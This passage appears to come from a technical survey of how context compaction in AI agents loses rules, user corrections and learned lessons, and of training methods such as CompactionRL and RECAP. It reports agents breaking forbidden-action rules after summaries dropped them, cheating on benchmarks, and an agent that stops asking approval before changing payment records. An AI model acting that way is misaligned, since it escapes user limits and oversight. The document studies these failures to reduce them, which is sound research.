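In fact, about 1.07 rules remained, so a rule in the first summary has a better chance of staying. Differences between models explain at least part of this. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary on average and never all three, while GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The two GPT models also compacted more often, so they make up more of the later summaries, which alone would raise the average.

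#### Does the agent break a rule it has lost?

Salle and colleagues checked whether agents broke rules between one compaction and the next. They excluded runs that had broken a rule before the first compaction, so that they would not blame a summary for earlier cheating. Agents broke a rule that the summary had omitted in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 per cent) and a rule that it still stated in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, compaction cannot explain most of the cheating, because 10 of the 12 runs that cheated had done so before any compaction.

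Losing a rule had a much larger effect on the inbox agent, probably because deleting emails was the obvious next step in its task, whereas an agent writing a program seldom needs the internet. If so, a missing rule is most dangerous when the task itself leads towards the forbidden action. Losing the payment rule carries this risk, because an agent that works on payment software will sooner or later have a reason to change the records.

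### Corrections from the user

ProgramBench runs involve no user after the first message, so they cannot show what happens to users' corrections. Salle and colleagues therefore also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents from the SWE-chat collection. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied. It then judged whether an agent reading only the next summary would know about each one.

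The summaries preserved 81 per cent of the constraints, far more than in CONPACT. But the losses were uneven:

- Summaries lost 6.2 per cent of feature requirements, such as a button the program should have.
- They lost 35.9 per cent of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases.
- They lost 36.8 per cent of limits on what the agent may touch.

When a second, stricter model from another company did the judging, the measured total loss was 24.5 per cent instead of 19, but the contrast between features and the other two groups was the same.

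Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs rules only to continue correctly. An omitted rule is also harder to recover from the files than omitted work. If the summary leaves out a half-finished button, the agent can still find it in the code. In our example, the correction about the template may leave no such trace. The agent might find that the template has changed but not that the user objected to editing the generated file.

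The 269 constraints came from any point before the compaction, so these figures mix opening rules with later corrections. CONPACT varied where an instruction appeared in the history. For most summarizers, instructions near the end survived more often than those at the start, though not in tool-use histories. Wang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the summary request, which comes right after the history and so is closest to the latest messages. A correction made shortly before compaction should therefore be more likely to survive than one made hours earlier. By the next compaction, that correction is at most a line in an old summary.

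Repeating an instruction also helped, though the benefit levelled off at about 30 repetitions. In the records of real software work, agents sometimes restated a constraint, which probably explains why keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 per cent of the constraints. The agents in Laskin's grid rooms kept the location of the key in the same way.

#### A separate list of instructions

Because user messages are easy to identify, a harness can treat them separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a list. The harness then added the list to the otherwise unchanged summary. The table shows how often instructions survived and how often a model followed them, averaged over several summarizers. The test of following gave the model two answers to choose from, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

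| History | Survived in summary (%) | Survived in list (%) | Followed with summary alone (%) | Followed with list added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Online research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

This is a large improvement for little computation, since the extra model took at most 13 seconds per history. It also did much better than asking the summarizer to look for such instructions, which still left survival below 40 per cent on the chats. In the published description, the extra model only adds to the list. If a user changed an instruction halfway, the list would contain both versions, and the agent would have to work out which one applies.

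The list would keep the rule about payment records and the correction about the template. It would leave out the lesson about the tests, because the extra model doesn't read anything the agent wrote.

### Why scores often hold up

Salle and colleagues found that agents often do not perform much worse after compaction, even with so many instructions missing. Besides ProgramBench, they used PaperBench, where an agent writes the code to reproduce a machine learning paper, and PostTrainBench, where it has to improve a small language model within ten hours. They triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. From the lowest threshold to the highest, the number of compactions per run fell from about 15 to about 2 for GPT-5.4, and from about 5 to about 0.7 for Claude Opus 4.6.

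The scores of these two models barely changed with the threshold. Both have windows of about a million tokens, as does Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compacted too rarely to test the threshold's effect. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, but 0.38 at 160,000. Its score on ProgramBench stayed roughly level. The PostTrainBench results were too variable to support a conclusion for any model.

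The researchers also compared five methods at the threshold of 160,000 tokens. In the default method, the model summarizes its own work. The PaperBench scores were as follows:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by the same model | 0.59 | 0.38 | baseline |
| Also delete old tool results | about the same | about the same | about the same |
| Also save the full context to a file | about the same | 0.24 | about the same |
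| Remove old private reasoning first | 0.43 | no drop | no drop |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 | no clear drop |

No method did better than the plain summary. It is surprising that the saved file didn't, since it contained everything the summary left out and the summary included its location. A likely reason is that agents search the file only if they suspect something is missing. A searchable log did help the agents of Fox's group on ARC-AGI-3, perhaps because the games' hidden rules gave them an obvious reason to consult it.

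The evidence is thin because the researchers used only three papers from PaperBench and two programs from ProgramBench, running each task twice per setting, so a PaperBench score is based on about six runs. The compaction thresholds were also only 16 to 38 per cent of the larger windows, so the results do not apply to agents that fill most of a million-token window before they compact.

#### What the files remember

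Salle and colleagues think that scores held up mainly because the benchmarks give the agent a fixed goal and a place to save its work, so it can recover much of what it needs from its own files. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped one successful run of each task after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its steps. One of twelve models then shortened the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent continued from the shortened history, with the original task instructions kept word for word and as many steps as the successful run had left.

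The agent finished 56.7 per cent of the tasks on average. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5, finishing 68.5 per cent. The instructions could not be lost, so the benchmark measures the loss of progress and evidence, not rules.

The timing of compaction had opposite effects on web search and software repair. The table shows the percentage of tasks finished, averaged over the twelve summarizers. In the last column, the agent had the partly repaired files but no record of the earlier work.

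| Run stopped after | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of steps | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

A late compaction puts more at risk in a search, where almost everything the agent has found is in its context, than in coding, where more of the work is already in the files. When Chen and colleagues also removed the file changes at the 75 per cent point of coding tasks, the agent finished only 15.6 per cent of the tasks in the remaining steps. Early in a coding task, the summary did not help. The histories at that point averaged 2,300 tokens, so a summary a tenth as long is hardly more than a paragraph.

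Compaction may not explain the whole drop from three successes in three to 56.7 per cent. The step limit came from a successful run, and an agent with its full history would sometimes exceed it too. The headline score is not adjusted for such failures.

#### Keeping only the plan

When a harness cut most of an agent's history in one test, keeping the agent's plan did not raise its completion rate. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested the open model Llama 3.1 70B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. The agent completed 56.7 per cent of runs with its full history, 22.0 per cent when the harness kept only the system prompt and the four most recent messages, and 20.7 per cent when the harness kept the plan as well.

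An earlier version of *Plans Don't Persist* (2026) attributed the loss of 34.7 percentage points to removing the plan. In the revised version, Mehta and Datta say the loss can't be attributed to the plan, because the harness also removed older actions and observations and the conditions differed in other ways. They no longer have the table of individual runs, so they give no margins of error.

The agent probably needed those observations more than the plan. A plan may include finding a mug and heating it, but only the history records which cupboards the agent has already searched. Mehta and Datta also compared the model's internal activity with and without the plan in its history, and the results are consistent with this. On a scale where 0 means no difference in direction, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second, when both histories contained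 the first action and its result. In another model, Qwen3, the difference grew over time instead, so this pattern is not general.

### Plans that the summarizer added

A summary can also contain things that were never in the history. Chen and colleagues found two common ways that summaries led to failure. Agents often repeated work they had already done when a summary omitted something important, and they were more likely to stop early with an unchecked answer when a summary presented a guess as settled.

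*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) traces part of this problem to the requests that harnesses send to the summarizer. Of 29 requests from widely used agent systems, 21 ask for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. The summarizer therefore has to plan, and the agent finds those plans in the same list as the facts.

To measure the effect, Min and Chen ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, using OpenClaw's summary format. They split 667 summaries into 26,881 entries and had another model check whether each entry contained information from the apps' output or the previous summary. Only 3.4 per cent of exact details, such as names and numbers, had no such source, compared with 67.7 per cent of open to-do items and 86.1 per cent of pending user requests. The checking model tended to miss genuine sources, so the true shares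 are probably lower.

In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The compaction summary listed this as a to-do item to send the friend the list of movies. The agent sent every title in the user's note, including some the friend had not asked for. The harness never compressed the original request, so it was still in the agent's context, but the agent followed the to-do item instead.

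Min and Chen examined 35 failed runs and found that in 29 of them the agent made its mistake while following a particular entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any output and 3 contradicted the output. This is strong evidence that agents act on what the summarizer writes, but weaker evidence that the summaries caused all 29 failures, because an agent with its full history might have misread some of the same requests.

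A comparison with uncompressed runs shows more clearly how much performance compaction loses. On 168 other AppWorld tasks, the same model averaged 84.1 per cent with its full history and 76.8 per cent with summaries. The gap was wider for the share of tasks solved in all three runs, which was 78.6 per cent with the full history and 64.3 per cent with summaries. Dropping the oldest history instead of summarising it lowered the average to 53.2 per cent. The tasks were short, and their uncompressed contexts peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average.

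One remedy is to delete every summary entry that has no source before the agent reads the summary. This increased the share of tasks solved in all three runs by between 2.1 and 8.9 per cent across two benchmarks and two models. The filter has to run at every compaction because the summarizer invents new plans each time.

Such a filter might also delete some of what an agent has learned. The entry "Run the tests one at a time, because two share a temporary file" contains a fact that could have come from the test logs, so the filter should keep it. But it might delete the shorter entry "Run the tests one at a time", which looks like a plan without a source, even though the agent had good evidence for it. Min and Chen did not test the filter on lessons like these.

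### Lessons the agent worked out itself

None of these studies compares an agent's learned adjustments just before and just after compaction. The tests of rules and corrections check for instructions that a person wrote, so the researchers know what should be in the summary. The other tests mostly measure whether the agent finishes its task. An agent can lose a lesson and still finish, because it never needs the lesson again or works it out a second time. It can also keep the lesson and fail for another reason.

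The search tasks in *CompAct-Bench* come closest to testing whether what an agent learns survives compaction, since the agent has to carry forward what it found. But the useful information in those tasks is mostly facts about the answer rather than better ways to search. Lencevicius compared summaries with truncation on games whose rules the agent had to learn, but measured scores over entire games rather than whether a particular discovery survived a compaction.

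A suitable test would have to look at behaviour, because a skill may never appear as a sentence in the context. Researchers could let an agent work until it has clearly changed its behaviour, for example until it has run the tests one at a time on several occasions. They would then copy the run at that point and continue it in three ways:

1. The agent keeps its full context.
2. The agent gets a summary in place of its context.
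3. The agent gets only the task instructions and the current files.

Each copy would then have to run the tests again. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of copies that run them one at a time, the share of the learning that the summary preserved is

R = (p₂ − p₃) / (p₁ − p₃)

Wang and colleagues use a similar formula to measure how well agents follow instructions after compaction. The copies with only files are necessary because the agent may have saved a script that runs the tests separately, which would preserve the habit even without the summary. In an invented example, 90 per cent of the agents with full context apply the lesson, compared with 50 per cent of those with a summary and 10 per cent of those with only the files. R is then (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.5, which means the summary preserved half of what the agent gained from the lesson.

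One such experiment would not be enough. A summary might lose the lesson but keep details that help the agent relearn it quickly, so researchers should also count how many failed runs each copy needs before it recovers the habit. A summary might also keep the habit but lose the evidence for it, as the bandit player's note "A is better" does. To detect this, researchers could give each test its own temporary file and see how soon the agent goes back to running all the tests together.

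The same method could compare how well compaction preserves a rule and a conflicting lesson, such as the rule about the payment records and the agent's impression that approval is automatic. If the summary keeps the impression but drops the rule, the agent may stop asking for approval after compaction, even though it asked every time before.

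## Training agents to learn through compaction

If a summary leaves out the lesson about the tests, the agent loses nothing until it runs the tests again. Outer training can therefore reward a good summary only if the run continues from it. In ordinary training, a run ends when the context window is full, so the model never writes a summary or works from one. A harness can ask for summaries once people are using the model, but the model will have had no practice judging which details its future work will depend on.

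The recurrent networks in the bandit experiments did get this practice, because outer training shaped what they kept in their state. Compaction during training gives a language model similar practice, because the summary becomes part of its state and the same weights produce both the summary and the agent's actions.

Earlier work from 2025 includes *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues), which trained a model to overwrite a fixed-length memory while reading a long document; *ReSum*, which trained search agents to continue from summaries; and *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, which let an agent branch into a subtask and keep only a summary of the outcome. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained tool use and summaries together. The baselines in the two experiments that follow are modeled on their method, SUPO.

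### One reward for the work and the summaries

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, trained two open models on software repair: GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion weights and a window of 64,000 tokens, and GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion weights and a window of 80,000. A training run goes as follows:

1. The agent works until fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in the window, which is also the most that a single response can take up.
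2. The harness asks the model for a summary. The request lists what to cover, including the user's requests, the files examined or changed, errors and how the agent dealt with them, and pending work.
3. The harness builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns word for word. A turn is one response together with its result, and the summary covers only what came before these two.
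4. The agent continues from the new context. It can compact up to three times, so a run can use about four windows of text.
5. When the run ends, the agent gets a reward if it solved the task.

Li and colleagues divide the agent's run into execution segments, in which it works on the task, and summary segments. The final reward applies to every segment. They don't score the summaries separately, because a hand-made score might not reflect which details help the agent continue.

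To turn the reward into a training signal, a second network called the critic estimates how well the run is likely to go from each point. If the run goes better than the critic estimated, training makes the tokens that led there more likely. A success can therefore reinforce an instruction such as "Run the tests one at a time" in a summary written many steps earlier. It also reinforces every other sentence in that summary, so training can separate the useful sentences from the rest only over many runs.

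Dividing a run into segments creates two problems. Summaries are much shorter than the work around them, so if each segment had equal weight, a token in a summary would count far more than a token of work, and runs with more compactions would count more than others. Li and colleagues give every token equal weight instead. The software also processes each segment separately, which makes the final reward seem to arrive at the end of each one, however early it came in the run. They correct for this with

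Â = (γλ)ᴺ · A

where A is the credit calculated within the segment, N is the number of tokens the model produced in later segments, and γλ is a number just below 1. With an invented γλ of 0.99998 and 20,000 later tokens, a summary keeps about 67 per cent of its credit.

Training with both corrections raised the share of problems that GLM-4.5-Air solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 59.8 to 66.4 per cent. Without equal weight for tokens, it reached only 60.0 per cent, and without the correction for distance, 63.0 per cent. A version of SUPO, which gives the same credit to every token in a run, reached 61.8 per cent.

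However, the discount gives earlier summaries less credit than later ones, even though an early summary may preserve a lesson from the first hour that decides whether the agent succeeds.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also gives credit to the work that a summary draws on. The model cites the earlier turns that contained critical evidence, and those turns earn extra credit if the run succeeds. The extra credit is largest when several successful runs on the same task cite similar turns and no failed run does. In the payment example, the test run that exposed the shared file could earn credit this way, so training would reward the discovery as well as the memory of it. On BrowseComp-Plus search questions, the method beat the strongest baseline by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-weight model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-weight one. The test had only 83 questions, so these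 leads amount to about seven and five questions.

### Learning to write summaries and to work from them

Li and colleagues tested their models on 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a varied set of command-line tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, averaged over three test runs.

| Training | Compaction in the test | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
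|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| None | yes | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary | no | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary | yes | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, no credit for summaries | yes | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | yes | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

After ordinary training, the smaller model did worse on both benchmarks when the harness compacted its context. The larger model benefited from compaction, but less than it did with CompactionRL.

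The models in the fifth row practised working from summaries, but training gave no credit to the summary text, so this row separates the skill of using summaries from the skill of writing them. On SWE-bench, that practice accounts for most of the gain, and credit for the summaries added only 1.5 to 1.9 points. On Terminal-Bench, practice alone did little or nothing, and credit for the summaries added 7.8 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger. The researchers don't explain the difference, but the files in a software project may preserve so much of the work that the agent depends less on a good summary.

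CompactionRL also beat ordinary training that used a 160,000-token window and no compaction, by 2.4 points on SWE-bench and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. But the compacting agent could use up to 320,000 tokens over its four windows, so this doesn't show that a summary is better than the full history.

#### Testing the summaries themselves

To test how much the summary matters, Li and colleagues kept the untrained GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 55.5 per cent of 200 SWE-bench problems with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5 per cent with its own and 49.0 per cent with Qwen3-30B-A3B's, a difference of 13 problems between the best and worst.

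They also had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 runs from 0 to 5. Summaries by the model trained with CompactionRL averaged 3.52, against 3.30 after ordinary training, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 0.02 to 0.42. For an inner learner, the most relevant of the five grades covers how well a summary preserves failures, diagnoses and rejected approaches. That grade was only 0.10 higher with CompactionRL (3.48 against 3.38), while the grade for preserving the task's requirements was 0.33 higher (4.00 against 3.67). CompactionRL seems to have improved how well summaries preserve requirements more than how well they preserve failures, although these differences are small.

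How a summary records past failures can affect whether an agent finishes its task. In one comparison, the ordinarily trained model's summary listed an old database error as current, although a later test had passed, and the agent kept working on that error until it failed the task. In the run after CompactionRL training, the summary recorded which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had damaged the source code. The agent then repaired the file and finished the task.

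These experiments don't test long chains of summaries, because a lesson seldom had to pass through more than one or two. With compaction turned off, the trained GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.1 per cent of the SWE-bench problems. Allowing one compaction raised this to 65.3 per cent, and allowing three raised it only to 66.4 per cent.

### RECAP: comparing behaviour with and without the history

The final reward is weak evidence of how good any one summary is, because many other decisions also affect the outcome. Despite this, *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) doesn't score individual memories, since nobody can specify exactly what each one should contain. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring a summary on its effect on behaviour. The agent should act as it would have with its original context.

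They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a 32,000-token context window. After each compaction, the agent kept the task instructions, the summary and its most recent interaction. As the agent continued, the training software calculated how likely each of its tokens would have been with the original context still in place. The teacher is therefore the same model with its full context, and it only scores the agent's tokens without generating any runs itself.

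For a summary m, the behaviour distortion is

D(m) = E[ Σ_j KL( π(· | h̃, s_j) ‖ π(· | h, s_j) ) ]

Here h is the original context, h̃ is the shortened one, and s_j is everything that has happened between the compaction and token j. The model's probabilities for the next token are π, and E stands for the average over possible continuations. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

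KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

It is zero when the two sets are the same. As an invented example, suppose the coding agent is about to run the tests and a single token determines how. With its full context, it would run them one at a time with probability 0.9. If the summary keeps the lesson and the probability falls only to 0.85, this token adds about 0.01 to the distortion. If the summary drops the lesson and the probability falls to 0.2, the token adds about 1.36.

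This measure produces two training signals. A summary earns more when the distortion after it is lower than in other runs of the same task at the same compaction. Each later action a also gets a signal of its own,

ln( π(a | h, s) / π(a | h̃, s) )

which is positive if the model would have been more likely to take that action with its full context. RECAP multiplies both signals by a weight λ and adds them to the ordinary credit for success.

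The training signal for actions can't restore a lesson that the summary has dropped, because the weights don't store which two tests collide in a particular project. It can teach the agent to use the summary's remaining contents better, and it might also teach general habits, such as checking for shared files before running tests.

#### Results and ablations

Jiang and colleagues tested on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The figures are percentages solved, averaged over four test runs.

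| Training | Window (tokens) | Compaction | Search questions | Software problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128,000 | no | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Reward for success | 128,000 | no | 63.8 | 55.5 |
| None | 32,000 | yes | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Reward for success | 32,000 | yes | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| Adding the summary signal | 32,000 | yes | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| Adding the action signal | 32,000 | yes | 60.3 | 47.1 |
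| RECAP (both signals) | 32,000 | yes | 62.8 | 51.1 |

On the search questions, RECAP came within a point of the agent with the much larger window, and on the software problems it closed about half the gap. It also needed fewer tool calls than training on success alone, which fits with the agent repeating less of its earlier work. When the researchers shrank the window to 16,000 tokens, which made compaction more frequent, RECAP still answered at least 60 per cent of the search questions.

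The summary signal is the part that directly rewards keeping what the agent learned. On its own it barely helped, lowering the search score by 1.5 points and raising the software score by 1.1. Adding it to the action signal raised the search score by 2.5 points and the software score by 4.0. A plausible explanation is that a better summary helps only if the agent has learned to use it.

The gain on software is less certain than it looks in the table. Jiang and colleagues tried four values of λ, and the scores were 51.1, 46.3, 46.5 and 49.8 per cent as λ rose from 0.03 to 1. Two of these are slightly below the 46.8 per cent reached with the reward for success alone. They chose the best value on separate problems, which is fair, and suggest that long software tasks make compaction harder to learn. But the uneven pattern could also mean that scores vary by several points from one training run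 to another. The published margins of error don't include that variation, because they come from repeated tests of the same trained model.

### What behaviour distortion preserves

RECAP directly tests whether learned adjustments survive compaction by comparing the model's probabilities at every token with and without the agent's full context. Nobody has to specify the lesson in advance, so RECAP can detect a skill that the agent never put into words, such as a preference for certain search terms, if removing the history behind it changes those probabilities.

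The measure treats bad habits in the same way. If an afternoon of instant approvals has led the coding agent to stop asking before it changes payment records, a summary that makes it ask again increases the distortion. Likewise, the agent that looped over its old moves in *Pokémon* would be a poor teacher, because a summary that broke the loop would score badly. The reward for success discourages such habits only when they make the agent fail, and skipping a request for approval usually saves time.

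*TAMTRL* (2026) limits this risk by multiplying instead of adding. It also uses a teacher to score each update of a memory, but the reward for an update is

R = p · r

where p is the teacher's score and r is the reward for the final answer. If the answer is wrong, every update earns nothing, so training never rewards agreement with the teacher in a failed run. In a successful run, a harmful habit can still earn a reward.

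Much of an agent's behaviour also has nothing to do with what it has learned, such as how it phrases a comment or which of two harmless files it opens first, but all of it counts towards the distortion. RECAP's software averages the differences over all the tokens the agent produces until the next compaction. Suppose the agent forgets the lesson and runs the tests together, at a token whose probability is 0.8 with the summary and 0.1 with the full context. The difference at that token is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, but it changes the average over 4,000 tokens by only about 0.0005. Small differences in wording could easily outweigh that.

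Another problem is that the comparison stops at the next compaction. If the agent doesn't run the tests before then, the summary gets no credit for the lesson. The teacher at the second compaction has only the context from just before it, which already contains the first summary in place of the original events. If the first summary dropped the lesson, the teacher doesn't have it either, and the distortion from then on can be zero. Jiang and colleagues confirm that later distortion sends no signal back to earlier summaries, and only the reward for success covers the whole chain of summaries.

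### Composer

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer 2, this way. The model began as Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained it further on tasks meant to resemble real programming sessions. When the context reaches a fixed length, the harness prompts the model to summarize it. The model reasons about what to keep, writes the summary, and continues from the summary, its plan and a list of remaining tasks. As in CompactionRL, the final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries.

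Cassano and Rush report in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the trained summaries halved the error from compaction compared with a carefully written prompt. The trained summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the prompted ones averaged more than 5,000. These results come from Cursor's own benchmark, and the post doesn't define the error or give enough detail for others to check the figure.

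Its example is more informative about what a trained summary can carry. An early version of Composer took 170 turns to make the video game *Doom* run on an unusual emulator. The emulator used its own numbers for basic operations such as reading a file, so a program built with the standard tools would not work. One summary recorded this, along with the compiler settings that had stopped an immediate crash. The agent had learned these things during the run and needed them afterwards. But it had also built them into its code and build file, so it might have recovered them from disk without the summary. A single example chosen by the company also can't show that training made the difference.

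Composer's reward could also encourage learning because Cursor subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns. An agent that forgets why the tests fail and has to work it out again would therefore get a lower reward, even if it completes the task. CompactionRL rewards only success, so relearning doesn't lower its agent's reward unless it makes the agent fail or run out of steps. RECAP's distortion signals can discourage relearning, since the model would be less likely to repeat the work if it still had its full context.

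OpenAI also trains its models with compaction, and CompactionRL is part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights. None of the published results for these larger systems separately measures how well they retain what they learn.

### Whether the tasks require learning

Training through compaction rewards an agent for doing whatever its training tasks require. If the agent can succeed by remembering its goal, some facts and its progress, training will produce summaries that keep those things. Such training won't necessarily produce an agent that discovers how an unfamiliar environment works and uses that knowledge later.

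The tasks in these papers seldom make such reuse necessary:

- *MemAgent* trains on questions about long documents. The model has to keep facts, but it never acts and so has no behaviour to adjust.
- BrowseComp-Plus requires many searches to answer one question. An agent may find that some kinds of search work better than others, but mostly it has to remember what it found.
- SWE-bench asks for one repair in an existing program. The agent may learn how to run the tests or which fix fails, but its changes remain in the files. In addition, 106 of the 200 problems in the CompactionRL tests come from Django, a popular web framework that the models probably know already from their training text.
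- Terminal-Bench and Cursor's tasks are more varied. The *Doom* problem does require the agent to find out how a strange machine works and to use that for the rest of the run, but neither paper reports how many tasks are like it.

Salle and colleagues call benchmarks with a fixed goal and lasting files "compaction-friendly", but the same features make a task poorly suited to training agents to write good summaries. If the agent can easily recover a lesson, keeping it in the summary hardly improves the reward.

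A rough calculation shows how weak the signal can be. Suppose that an agent needs a certain lesson again in 5 per cent of runs, and that in those runs it succeeds 60 per cent of the time with the lesson and 40 per cent without. Keeping the lesson then raises the overall success rate by

0.05 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.01

or one percentage point. It would take about 5,000 runs with the lesson and 5,000 without it for this gain merely to equal its standard error. GLM-4.5-Air's entire training with CompactionRL used about 11,000 runs. If every run needed the lesson, the gain would be 20 points, and about a dozen runs of each kind would be enough. A critic reduces the noise, so the real numbers would be lower, but the contrast would remain.

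The tasks that Jiang and colleagues used for LaMer do require the agent to reuse what it has learned, since it faces the same board again after a failure. A comparable task for compaction would hide a feature of the environment that changes between instances, so that the weights can't store the answer. The agent would have to discover the feature before a compaction and need it afterwards, with no copy in the files and a penalty for having to discover it again. In different versions of the payment job, the tests might fail because two of them share a file, because a cache is stale or because the clock is wrong. The interrupted bandit task on which Ma's group trained a small network already has this form.
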